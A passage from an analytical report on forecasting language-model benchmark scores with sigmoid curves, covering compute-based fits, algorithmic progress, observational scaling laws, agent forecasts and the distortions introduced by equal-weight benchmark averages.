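The average errors also depend on which benchmarks the researchers included. Bhagia and colleagues left out BoolQ and Winogrande, two of the ten tests in their suite, because the ladder models' scores on them didn't rise steadily. A forecaster who wants to predict scores on a particular benchmark can't leave it out.

Lourie and colleagues suggest that this is a common problem, since only 18 of their 46 tasks improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. They classified the shapes of existing results and didn't make held-out forecasts, so the other 28 tasks don't count as failed predictions. They consider tasks with a flat start and a sudden rise hard to extrapolate. The broken power law is the only curve in Apple's comparison that can follow scores that fall and later recover, and no curve can extrapolate scores that show no trend.

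A task can also be predictable in one series and not in another. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that shared several training text collections and ten test tasks. On CommonsenseQA, scores went up and down in one study and followed a clean trend in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, one study showed no trend because its models' losses covered too narrow a range, while the other covered a wider range and did show a trend.

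In a two-stage fit, the curve from loss to score holds only for the text on which the forecaster measured the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on another collection, RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. They plotted the same CoQA scores against loss on C4 and against loss on computer code. The RedPajama models scored higher than C4 models with the same loss on C4, but lower than C4 models with the same loss on code.

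## Do sigmoids predict the scores of models from many developers?

Most forecasters have no training series of their own, so they use released models, whose developers each chose their own training text, architecture and fine-tuning. Sigmoids fitted to such models have described the best scores at a given level of compute about as well as a more flexible curve, and on several benchmarks those best scores barely changed from one quarter to the next. But compute alone predicts a particular model's score poorly, and the largest test of these curves covered only levels of compute that the fitted models had already reached.

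### Same compute, different scores

In Epoch AI's data, scores rise with each tenfold increase in compute by 12 points on GPQA Diamond and about 17 points on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. Scores scatter around both trends, but much more on MATH Level 5.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 33% | 21% |
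| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 38% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | July 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 45% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | – | 58% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 51% | 45% |

The three models of about 70 billion parameters used nearly the same compute, yet their MATH scores range from 22% to 58%. Qwen2.5-72B also beat Llama 3.1-405B with a fifth of the compute. No curve based on compute alone can closely fit all of these scores.

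The compute estimates that set the models' horizontal positions are uncertain too. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI started from a press report that training cost less than €20 million and guessed the price and efficiency of the chips. For GLM-4, it used a speculative size of 200 billion parameters and allowed for a tenfold error in either direction. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, that range corresponds to 24 points on GPQA. Gemini 1.5 Flash was trained partly on the outputs of the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, so even with full disclosure, a forecaster would have to decide whether to count the larger model's compute.

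Epoch AI's plot leaves out OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored 70% on GPQA Diamond, because the model has no compute estimate. Even if it had one, an axis of training compute would not include the compute the model uses to work through a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

The 12-point trend is straight, but this is weak evidence against a sigmoid. A line that passes through 40% at 10^24.5 FLOP and rises by 12 points per order of magnitude has the same height and slope at that point as a logistic curve with k = 1, a chance level of 25% and a ceiling of 100%. The two differ by about one point at 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP and by four at the compute of Llama 3.1-405B, much less than the scatter between models. Yet the logistic curve reaches 90% at 10^27.8 FLOP and the line at 10^28.7, which is eight times as much compute. The straight line reached high scores first in earlier examples, but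 here the logistic curve does, because the models are still in its lower half, where it accelerates.

### When better algorithms look like extra compute

Epoch AI also reports that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 outperform older ones trained with the same compute, and attributes this to algorithmic progress. If the newer models on a graph also tend to be the larger ones, gains from better methods will look like gains from compute on a fitted curve.

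Suppose better algorithms are worth a orders of magnitude of compute per year. After t years, a model's normalised score follows

logit(s) = k(x + at − m).

If developers also increase compute by g orders of magnitude per year, t grows by 1/g for each unit of x. The slope of the logits against compute is then

k(1 + a/g)

instead of k. With k = 1, a = 0.25 and g = 0.5, it is 1.5. The slope rises further if compute growth slows while algorithms keep improving, as in this invented example, where g falls to 0.25 after the second year.

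| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Score with year-0 algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 10²⁵ | 38% | 27% |
| 4 | 10^25.5 | 62% | 38% |

The apparent slope is 1.5 between the first two models and 2.0 between the last two, although the effect of compute never changed. Extending the steeper slope gives a forecast of 90% at 10^26.3 FLOP, but a developer who starts from the year-4 model and only adds compute will need 10^27.2 FLOP to reach that score, seven times as much. The forecast would be right only if algorithms kept improving at the same rate relative to compute.

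The opposite bias occurs when newer models are small and efficient, because they raise the left side of the graph and flatten the curve. In an extreme case, a line through the GPQA scores of DeepSeek-V2 and the 2023 version of GPT-4 slopes downwards.

Some improvements also change the true slope, because they help large models more than small ones. One example is the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' way of dividing compute between model size and data to Chinchilla's. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) derives how much compute this switch saves at each scale. Under the formulas Finnveden used, the switch turns a logistic with k = 1 into one with k = 1.2.

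One can try to separate these effects by giving each period and each developer its own adjustment. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using the logit of their MMLU-Pro scores. A tenfold increase in compute raised the logit by 0.79. Progress shared by all developers between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5. Differences between developers were larger. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much.

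Much of the variation remained after these adjustments. Among the ten main developers' models, one at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th. With the fitted slope, this gap corresponds to normalised scores of about 65% and 35% for two models from the same developer and period with equal compute. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in performance.

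The same study attributes 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. This result depends on the compute of a few top models, which the study estimates rose by a factor of nearly 5,000. Multiplying Epoch AI's figure for Llama 2-70B, the best model of the first period, by this factor would give about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, the best model of the last period. That is about a hundred times the compute of Llama 3.1-405B. If this figure is too high, the share that the study attributes to compute is also too high.

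Even after adjusting for time, the fit can be biased because developers don't choose their compute at random. Whitfill (2025) describes this problem for an earlier estimate based on loss in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. If the developers with the best algorithms in a given year also train the largest models, the fit overestimates the effect of compute and underestimates algorithmic progress, but if the best algorithms go into small models, it overestimates algorithmic progress. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, nearly all the evidence suggests that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, perhaps ten or more, but the estimates are extremely uncertain.

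### A capability score in place of compute

In 2024, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* proposed working around these differences in efficiency by predicting a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others, instead of from compute.

The researchers collected scores on eight standard benchmarks for 77 base models (models before fine-tuning) from 21 families. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for the most variation between models. The first combination, a kind of general capability score, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%.

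Using only the first combination, S, the method has two steps. Within a family f, capability rises in a straight line with log compute,

S = θ_f·log C + ν_f,

and the target benchmark follows a logistic curve in capability,

logit(s) = βS + α.

Each model family has its own θ and ν, but all families share β and α. Substituting the first equation into the second therefore gives each family its own logistic curve in compute, with its own slope and midpoint. S rose by 0.52 for each tenfold increase in compute for Llama 2 and by 0.13 for OPT, an older family from Meta. Part of that gap may come from the test scores themselves, because OPT's models are weak and scores near chance rise slowly.

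To test the method, the researchers fitted it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2-7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and predicted the scores of the other 30. They used four tasks that others had described as emergent. They lowered the cutoff for the two arithmetic tasks because too many of the fitted models scored near 100%. The typical errors, converted to percentage points, were as follows.

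| Task | Logistic in compute | Logistic in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

Both columns use a sigmoid, so the improvement comes from the horizontal axis. The researchers published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and later reported that the predictions also held for 20 models released afterwards, including Llama 3.1-405B. On AgentBench, a set of tasks for models that act over many steps, they predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 from those of weaker models, with a typical error of 1.5 points. The error for GPT-4 was 6 points on AgentBoard, a similar test.

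These predictions estimate one of a model's scores from its other scores. A forecaster can't calculate S for a model that doesn't exist yet, and can't avoid the differences between model families by predicting S from compute, because the relationship between compute and S varies by family. The method is still useful for estimating how a new model will do on an expensive test after its developer has run a few cheap ones.

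### The best scores at each level of compute

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (February 2026) still predicts from compute, but it predicts how high scores get at each level of compute after developers fine-tune their models. It ignores the many models that fall short, so a weak training recipe no longer pulls the curve down.

The data cover six benchmarks and include about 5,000 existing results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download, and results for 2,400 models that the researchers tested themselves. The compute figure counts only the base model's main training run, so all fine-tuned versions of one base model appear in a single column on the graph.

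For each benchmark, the researchers fitted a logistic curve with adjustable lower and upper limits to the 98th percentile of scores. Unlike an ordinary fit, which weights errors above and below the curve equally, theirs minimizes a loss that grows by 0.98 for every point by which a model's score exceeds the curve and by 0.02 for every point by which it falls short. If a share q of the models lies above the curve, raising the curve slightly reduces the loss in proportion to 0.98q and increases it in proportion to 0.02(1 − q). These effects balance when q = 0.02, so the best curve leaves about 2% of models above it.

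They didn't fit sigmoids directly to the highest scores because a single odd model can set a record. One fine-tuned version of the small Llama-3.2-1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The next best model built on the same base scored 36%. Records also tend to rise just because more people submit models.

The researchers divided the leaderboard into four periods. The first ended in June 2024, and the other three lasted three months each, ending in March 2025. They fitted each curve to one period and tested it on the next. The main alternative to the sigmoid was a spline, a flexible rising curve made of joined pieces, which they also kept between 0% and 100%. In the table, the fitting loss is the average penalty described above, multiplied by 1,000. The coverage error is the gap between 98% and the actual share of models on or below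 the curve.

| Curve | Loss, same period | Loss, next period | Coverage error, same period | Coverage error, next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One constant score | 5.35 | 6.23 | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| Separate constant per compute range | 4.01 | 5.00 | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Spline | 4.00 | 4.92 | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| Sigmoid | 4.08 | 4.93 | 1.8% | 2.2% |

The spline fits the period it was fitted to slightly better, as a more flexible curve should. In the next period, the two curves have practically equal losses, and the sigmoid has a slightly smaller coverage error. This is a good reason to use the sigmoid, which is simpler, but not a reason to prefer a logistic to a Gompertz, because the researchers didn't test a Gompertz. The coverage errors are also larger than they look. If an error of 2.2 percentage points is all in one direction, 4.2% of new models exceed a limit that only 2% should exceed.

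The researchers tested each curve only where the compute of the two periods overlapped, to avoid extrapolating. The results show that a curve can stay valid for the next quarter's models at levels of compute already seen, but forecasters can't tell from them whether it predicts the scores of larger models.

### Stable limits, except in mathematics

The limit hardly moved between periods on BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR (a test of reasoning about long stories), and coverage errors on these four benchmarks stayed within 2%. It moved more on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. On both, more new models than expected scored above the limit from the first period.

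The stability on MMLU-Pro may be consistent with the 7.5-fold gain in efficiency that *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found on the same benchmark. That gain took about 20 months. If it was spread evenly, it raised scores near the middle of the curve by roughly 2.6 points per quarter, which a comparison of neighbouring quarters could easily miss. The gain is also in average efficiency, whereas the stability is in the best scores.

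The 2,400 newly tested models cover a longer period, with releases from April 2024 to March 2026. The leaderboard's limits still lay above the best new scores on most tasks, and the main exceptions were again on MATH Level 5. This test is one-sided, because a limit that is much too high would also pass. In mathematics, the limit rose mainly for models with a lot of compute, with little sign of a general rise among smaller ones. The curve therefore became steeper instead of just shifting to the left.

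The difference between tasks probably comes from fine-tuning and other training after the main run. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* finds that base models are already close to the limit on MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. Better methods for this later training therefore have much more room to raise scores on those two benchmarks. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* estimates that shared efficiency improved by a factor of 11 on MATH Level 5, compared with 7.5 on MMLU-Pro, which fits this explanation.

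The contrast is clearer in a separate fit by model size. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated limit on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. The rise on MMLU-Pro is consistent with the stable curve in compute, because developers now train models of a given size on far more text and so use more compute. For example, training Llama 3-8B took almost nine times as much compute as training Llama 2-7B.

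The researchers also fitted curves to leading commercial models whose compute is known or estimated. GPQA Diamond scores clearly rose with compute, and the sigmoid and the spline were again similar. Scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME competition did not rise with compute, whereas Epoch AI's analysis found a gain of 17 points in mathematics per tenfold increase. The choice of models may explain the difference, since a few recent models with modest compute and strong reasoning training would be enough to flatten the curve.

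### Forecasting agents from release dates

A forecaster can also predict scores from release date, letting the date stand for everything that changes over time, including better methods. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with forecasts from compute. Two of its six forecasting methods use a logistic curve to predict the benchmark score directly from compute or release date. The other four use a straight line to predict a capability measure, then a logistic curve to convert that measure into a benchmark score. The measure is either the first principal component of other benchmark scores or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

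They tested the routes on 38 models and the same six benchmarks as the leaderboard study. They sorted the models by date into four groups, fitted each route to the earliest group and predicted the second group's scores, then fitted it to the first two groups and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error in percentage points for frontier models, which are those that no earlier (or smaller) model had beaten.

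| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best two routes start from the release date. But the date was the worst single predictor in a separate test on all models, not just those at the frontier, with an error of 14.6 points against 10.2 for compute. Developers release small and large models at the same time, so the date is a poor predictor of an ordinary model's score. At the frontier, later dates reflect both larger training runs and better methods. Pimpale and colleagues cite a doubling time of nine months for the compute of large runs, which is 0.40 orders of magnitude per year. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of three each year, they add another 0.48, and a graph of scores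 against compute leaves out more than half of the total.

These errors come from very few frontier models and from test windows as short as two months, so they are weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead. Pimpale and colleagues chose the route from release date through Elo rating because both are public for nearly all leading models. They applied it to three benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools and work through tasks in many steps. One of the benchmarks, Cybench, tests agents on cybersecurity problems.

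| Benchmark | Simple agent, January 2026 | Best agent, January 2026 | Later target | 95% interval for the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% around March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% around December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.0 around December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The first two columns differ because a model's score depends heavily on the software around it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the team's simple setup, and 62% with the best public setup known to use the same model. The targets for the first two benchmarks assume the best setups. With the simple setup, the forecast date for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified moves to January 2028.

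On SWE-bench Verified, the best score was 80.9% when OpenAI published its audit in February 2026. The forecast of 87% for January was at least six points too high, which is within the typical error of the back-test. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecast to be too low, because it did not account for models that reason longer before answering. Their assumed ceiling of 100% may explain part of the error, since a curve with a ceiling of 83.6%, the lowest consistent with the audit, could not have reached 87%. The simple-agent forecast of 54% should be compared with other scores, because the published records come from agents that developers have tuned for the test.

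For RE-Bench, the team's curve has a ceiling of 1.67 and only reaches 1.0 at the end of 2026, while Lifland and Jurkovic's curve passes 1.5 that year. Lifland and Jurkovic's higher ceiling explains some of the gap, but the two forecasts also started from different scores. Lifland and Jurkovic used the best result from several attempts at each task, while the team's data came from agents that METR had made little effort to optimise.

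## What does equal weighting do to the graph?

Forecasters often combine many benchmarks into a single line by averaging the normalised scores with equal weights, then fit a sigmoid to the average. An average of sigmoids generally rises more gradually than a typical curve in the set, and a logistic fitted to it can put saturation too late or far too early. The average also depends on how the forecaster groups the tests, which ceilings they assume and which scores are missing.

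### Four tests and their average

The table uses four invented benchmarks, each with a chance level of 0% and a ceiling of 100%. Scores on each follow a logistic curve with slope k = 2, and the midpoints are at 10²², 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The last column gives the values of a single logistic curve fitted to the average score at those four levels of compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Easiest test | Hardest test | Average of all four | Fitted logistic |
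|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 11.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 6.1% |
| 10²² | 50.0% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 16.2% |
| 10²³ | 88.1% | 1.8% | 38.0% | 36.7% |
| 10²⁴ | 98.2% | 11.9% | 62.0% | 63.3% |
| 10²⁵ | 99.8% | 50.0% | 84.0% | 83.8% |
| 10²⁶ | 100.0% | 88.1% | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| 10²⁷ | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.5% | 97.9% |

The fitted curve is within about 1.3 points of the average at all four fitted levels, but its slope is only 1.1, a little more than half the slope of each test in the average. Each test score rises by 50 points per order of magnitude of compute at its steepest, while the average never rises by more than about 24, because scores on some tests have barely started to rise when others have almost levelled off.

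The fitted logistic reaches 95% at 10^26.2 FLOP. The true average reaches 95% at 10^25.8, so the forecast overestimates the compute needed by a factor of about 2.5. For a target of 99%, the factor is about 11.

The error grows because a single logistic has only one slope, while the average's logit rises faster as the average approaches the ceiling. The logit rises by 0.98 between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP and by 1.94 between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷. The later rise is larger because nearly all the remaining mistakes are on the hardest test, where scores still improve with a slope of 2.

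The size of the error depends on how far apart the midpoints are. If they were half an order of magnitude apart instead of a whole one, with the same centre and the same four models, the forecast for 95% would be only about 10% too high.

### Tests with different slopes

The error can also go the other way. Suppose two tests share a midpoint at 10²⁴ FLOP, but one has a slope of 0.5 and the other a slope of 2. Their average is 24.8% at 10²³ FLOP, 50% at 10²⁴ and 75.2% at 10²⁵. A logistic with a slope of 1.1 passes through all three points and reaches 95% at 10^26.7 FLOP. The true average doesn't reach 95% until 10^28.4, which takes more than 50 times as much compute, because the score on the test with the shallow slope rises so slowly.

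Both examples have a fitted slope of 1.1, but one forecast is too late and the other too early. A forecaster who sees only the average can't tell whether to move the forecast earlier or later. If the separate scores are available, the forecaster can fit a curve to each benchmark and then average the predicted scores. This gives exactly the right answer in these examples. With real data, its accuracy depends on the separate fits, and a fit to one noisy benchmark can be poor.

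### What psychologists learned about averaged curves

Psychologists met this problem in the 1950s, when they averaged the learning curves of many people or animals and tried to infer how each individual learned. *Combining Information from Multiple Participants*, a textbook chapter, illustrates it by simulating 100 learners. Each one guesses, with 50% accuracy, until a trial that differs from learner to learner, and then improves in a straight line. The average curve rises smoothly from the first trial, although no individual learner's curve does.

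In 1956, the psychologist William Estes worked out which formulas keep their form when curves are averaged. According to the chapter, his rule of thumb is that a formula does so if each parameter stands alone or multiplies something that depends only on the horizontal variable. A straight line, a + bx, meets this condition, and the average of several lines is a line with their average slope and intercept. The logistic curve doesn't meet it, because its slope and midpoint are inside the exponential. *On aggregation invariance of multinomial processing tree models* (Erdfelder, Quevedo Pütter and Schnuerch, 2024) lists the Gompertz curve, which Krajewski and colleagues used, among the formulas that don't keep their form, so switching to it wouldn't solve the problem.

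Estes's rule does suggest a way around this, which is to average the benchmarks' logits instead of their scores. On a logistic curve, the logit is kx − km, which is a straight line in x, so the average of several benchmarks' logits is also a straight line, whatever their slopes and midpoints. In the example with four tests, the average has a slope of 2 and crosses zero at 10^23.5 FLOP. The drawback is that logits are unreliable when scores are near chance or the ceiling.

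Averaging logits also measures something different from averaging scores. When all the tests have the same slope, it's equivalent to finding the compute at which each test reaches a given score and averaging the logarithms of those amounts. Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent* demonstrates this kind of horizontal averaging on five error curves with the same slope. The ordinary average is much shallower than any of them, while the horizontal average exactly matches the middle curve. For the four invented benchmarks, horizontal averaging shows a typical test reaching 95% at 10^25.0 FLOP, where the average score is only about 83%. The average score reaches 95% at 10^25.8 FLOP, and the hardest test reaches it at 10^26.5. "Saturation" could mean any of these three points, which span a factor of about 30 in compute.

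Horizontal averaging only works if every test reaches the score in question, so it fails when a test's true ceiling is lower. The Psychonomic Society article also warns that the method's apparent advantage may be largely illusory, since it doesn't give better estimates of the parameters in models of cognition.

### When the average favours the wrong formula

Averages can also mislead a forecaster who is choosing between formulas. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* considers students whose error rates fall exponentially with study time, as exp(−μt), where μ is a student's learning rate. If the rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible bell-like or one-sided shape with parameters a and b, the average error of a large group is

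(1 + bt)^(−a).

This is a power law, although no individual student's error follows one. With a = b = 1, the average learning rate is 1, and at t = 9 a student with that rate makes errors on about 0.01% of questions. The group's average error is 10%, nearly all of it from slow learners. In the same way, the shallow test delayed saturation in the example with two slopes. The proof also applies to one student who learns items of unequal difficulty, which is closer to one model taking many benchmarks.

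Real data show the same bias. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* describes Heathcote and colleagues' re-analysis of 40 data sets from 475 people learning skills. An exponential curve fitted better than a power law in more than 80% of individual cases, but averaging favoured the power law. In the forgetting study's own experiment, the power law's typical error was 31% larger than the exponential's when the researchers fitted each person separately. The difference was negligible when they fitted one curve of each kind to all 921 data points.

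So a close fit to an average benchmark score is weak evidence about the curve on any one test. For instance, the close logistic fit to *EdgeBench*'s average supports using a logistic for a similar average, but it doesn't show that each task follows one.

An average can hide sudden jumps too. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, simulated 50 learners who each jumped from guessing to near-perfect accuracy, but at different times. Their average accuracy rose gradually. Smith and Ell then lined up real learners' records by the moment each person mastered sorting patterns into two categories. Accuracy rose from about 56% before that moment to 97% after it, mostly within six trials. Lining up records this way can exaggerate a jump because it selects moments when scores happen to be high, but further simulations showed that the exaggeration was negligible here.

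Psychologists usually want the individual's curve and use the average to find it. A benchmark forecaster may want to know when the average itself will reach 95%. Averaging is reasonable for that purpose, but it would be a mistake to assume that the average must follow the same formula as the curves that make it up.

### Counting tests or counting categories

In an equally weighted average, the number of benchmarks in each category can greatly affect the graph, as it did with GPT-3. OpenAI's paper averaged all its benchmarks with equal weights. When Finnveden plotted that average against the logarithm of loss, it turned sharply upwards at the largest models. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* attributes the turn to a sudden rise in arithmetic scores. Arithmetic had ten benchmarks, while the mean was about 4.5 per category.

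When he averaged within each category and then across the 11 categories, most of the upturn disappeared. Categories contain 4.5 tests on average, which makes about 50 benchmarks, so the change reduced arithmetic's share of the weight from about 20% to 9%. Suppose the largest model beats the next one by 40 points in arithmetic and by 5 points on everything else. For the same answers, its average lead is 12 points if benchmarks are weighted equally and about 8 points if categories are.

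A forecaster who extends the steeper average will expect saturation sooner. Whether that's reasonable depends on how likely other abilities are to improve as suddenly as arithmetic did. Finnveden thought arithmetic and word-unscrambling improved suddenly because they are narrow tasks that become easy once a model learns the right method. If so, ten tasks that use the same method shouldn't count as ten separate pieces of evidence about general progress.

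Counting categories equally also distorts the graph. Finnveden pointed out that SAT analogies, a single unusual test, got the same weight as SuperGLUE, a standard suite of eight tests. The analogies test therefore had 9% of the total weight, and each SuperGLUE test had about 1%.

| Part of the average | Weight, benchmarks equal | Weight, categories equal |
|---|---|---|
| All ten arithmetic tests | 20% | 9% |
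| All eight SuperGLUE tests | 16% | 9% |
| SAT analogies | 2% | 9% |

These weights affected the later comparison with PaLM. SuperGLUE was the category where PaLM did better than the curve predicted, so giving it 16% of the weight instead of 9% would by itself have improved PaLM's average relative to the trend. Finnveden's 2022 update, *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, calls the weighting "totally arbitrary" and notes that SuperGLUE is a much more robust benchmark than Winograd, a category of pronoun questions that had the same weight.

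No grouping is neutral, because someone has to decide which category each test belongs in. A reading comprehension test that requires arithmetic could count as reading or math. Moving a test to a category with few members can change its weight more than any difference in its quality would justify.

### Ceilings are weights too

Even when every test has the same official weight, a raw point doesn't count the same on each. Normalising divides a score by the range between chance and the ceiling, so an extra raw point on a test adds

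1 / (ceiling − chance level)

to its normalised score. Finnveden guessed a maximum of 55 for translation, where the score has no chance level to speak of. A raw point there adds 1/55, which is 1.8 times the 1/100 that a point adds on a test running from 0% to 100%. Chance levels have the same effect.

| Chance level | Assumed ceiling | Weight of a raw point |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 25% | 100% | 1.3 |
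| 0% | 60% | 1.7 |
| 0% | 55% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 100% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 95% | 2.2 |

Normalising is meant to make some of this adjustment. On a two-option test, the distance from guessing to perfection is only 50 points, so each point is a larger share of it. Averaging raw scores would also weight the tests implicitly, but it would give less influence to tests with a narrow range. A translation score that can never exceed 55, for example, can't raise the average as much as a score that can reach 100.

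When a benchmark's ceiling is a guess, its weight in the average depends on that guess. Suppose a model has a translation score of 35. With an assumed maximum of 55, the normalised score is 0.64. Lowering the maximum to 45 raises it to 0.78, which adds 1.3 points, on a 100-point scale, to an average of 11 equally weighted categories. It also makes any further progress in translation count 22% more. Audits can shift weights unintentionally in the same way. Correcting the ceiling of FrontierMath's original Tier 4 from 100% to 60%, as Epoch AI's index does, would make each solved problem count for two-thirds more in an equal-weight average.

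Normalising magnifies noise by the same factor. On a 500-question test, a score of 75% has a standard error of 1.9 points. If the test has two options per question, the standard error of the normalised score is 3.9 points. Two-option tests therefore add more noise to the average than tests where the model writes its own answers, and equal weighting does not reduce that noise.

### Missing scores

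An equal-weight average also requires a score for every model on every test. Finnveden had only four results for GPT-4, so he compared it with curves for just those four tests. This keeps the comparison fair, but it leaves out most of the data on the earlier models, and each curve depends on a single benchmark.

If we average whatever scores exist, the result depends on which benchmarks were reported. On the four invented benchmarks, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP averages 62%. If its developer publishes only the two easiest results, the average is 93%, and with only the two hardest it is 31%. On the logistic fitted to the full average, a score of 93% corresponds to nearly two orders of magnitude more compute than the model used.

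The gaps in real data are unlikely to be random. Developers choose which results to publish, and they have little reason to run a new model on a test that earlier models have nearly solved. They may also test old models less often on new benchmarks. Newer models' averages will then include harder tests than older models' averages, which makes progress look slower than it was.

A forecaster can predict a model's missing benchmark scores from its other scores. This requires estimating how hard each benchmark is compared with the others, which is close to replacing the average with a fitted capability scale.

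### Changing the members of an index

Public indexes, which combine several benchmarks into one score, change which benchmarks they include as tests become too easy or turn out to be faulty. Artificial Analysis, for example, dropped SWE-bench Pro. Replacing a test may make an index better at ranking current models, but it breaks the series of scores that a forecaster wants to extend.

Suppose an index consists of the four invented benchmarks, and its maintainers replace the easiest, whose midpoint is at 10²² FLOP, with a harder one that has the same slope and a midpoint at 10²⁶ FLOP.

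| Training compute (FLOP) | Old index | New index | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 38.0% | 16.0% | 22.0 |
| 10²⁴ | 62.0% | 38.0% | 24.1 |
| 10²⁵ | 84.0% | 62.0% | 22.0 |
| 10²⁶ | 96.5% | 84.0% | 12.5 |

Each model loses between 12 and 24 points, though its answers to the three remaining tests haven't changed. If a forecaster compares the old index value for a model at 10²⁴ FLOP with the new value for one at 10²⁵ FLOP, both are 62%, so a tenfold increase in compute seems to have had no effect.

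Repeating the exchange could create a false plateau. If the maintainers swap in a harder test every time the leading model gains an order of magnitude of compute, the leader will score 62% each time. A sigmoid fitted to those headline numbers would level off at 62% because of the maintainers' choice of tests, not because of a limit on the models or the benchmarks.

The cleanest fix is to run the old models on the new test and recalculate the whole series. When that's impossible, a forecaster can use models with scores on both versions to convert one into the other. Subtracting a constant won't work, because the drop in the table is 24 points for one model and 12.5 for another. A constant shift in logits fails too, because the drop grows from 0.98 logits at 10²⁴ FLOP to 1.66 at 10²⁶. The conversion has to be a curve, and estimating it requires models with scores on both versions across the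 whole range.

Keeping the same benchmarks indefinitely also causes problems. A test on which every leading model scores 98% adds almost the same amount to each model's average, so it does little to show which is better. Finnveden expected newer, harder benchmarks such as MMLU and BIG-Bench to be more informative for this reason. A forecaster can still measure the trend on a fixed set and start a separate series for the new tests.

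### The case for equal weights

Despite these problems, equal weights give a forecaster fewer opportunities to adjust the result than weights picked by judgement or tuned to the data. Anyone with the scores can recalculate the average, and the forecaster can fix the rule before seeing how a new model does. PaLM's results fell on both sides of the curve, so someone who chose weights afterwards could have presented the model as ahead of the trend or behind it.

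Tuning weights to make the trend smoother would be even riskier. GPT-3's data contain eight models and 11 categories. The weights have to sum to one, so ten of them are free, more than the number of models. If negative weights are allowed, a forecaster could make the average pass exactly through almost any eight points, whether they lie on a line, a logistic or another curve, so the perfect fit would be worthless for prediction.

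Averaging also reduces noise. Estes and Maddox (2005), in *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits*, compared the risks of fitting models to individuals and to averages. Erdfelder and colleagues review this and similar work and report that averages give fairly trustworthy results when individuals differ only a little and the model is simple. When data are scarce, fits to averages can even be more reliable than individual fits. When individuals differ a lot, the averages can be seriously biased. The invented benchmarks show the same pattern, with an error of 10% when the midpoints were half an order of magnitude apart and 150% when they were a whole order apart.

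Psychologists can now compromise by fitting all the individual curves together. Each person gets their own parameters, but the model assumes that these come from a common distribution, so the estimates for someone with little data are pulled towards the group. The same method would let each benchmark keep its own slope and midpoint without relying entirely on a few noisy scores. A forecaster could still report the equal-weight average of the predicted scores.

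The forecaster can easily check how much the weights matter by repeating the forecast with benchmarks weighted equally, with categories weighted equally, and with each category left out in turn. If leaving out arithmetic moves the predicted date for reaching 95% by several years, the forecast depends mostly on arithmetic.

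## Can a fitted capability scale replace the average?

A forecaster can avoid averaging scores by giving each model a single capability number and each benchmark its own curve for turning that number into a score. Models then don't all need to be tested on the same benchmarks. But the result still depends on the assumed shape of the curves, the score ceilings, and which benchmarks the forecaster includes.

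### One capability number per model

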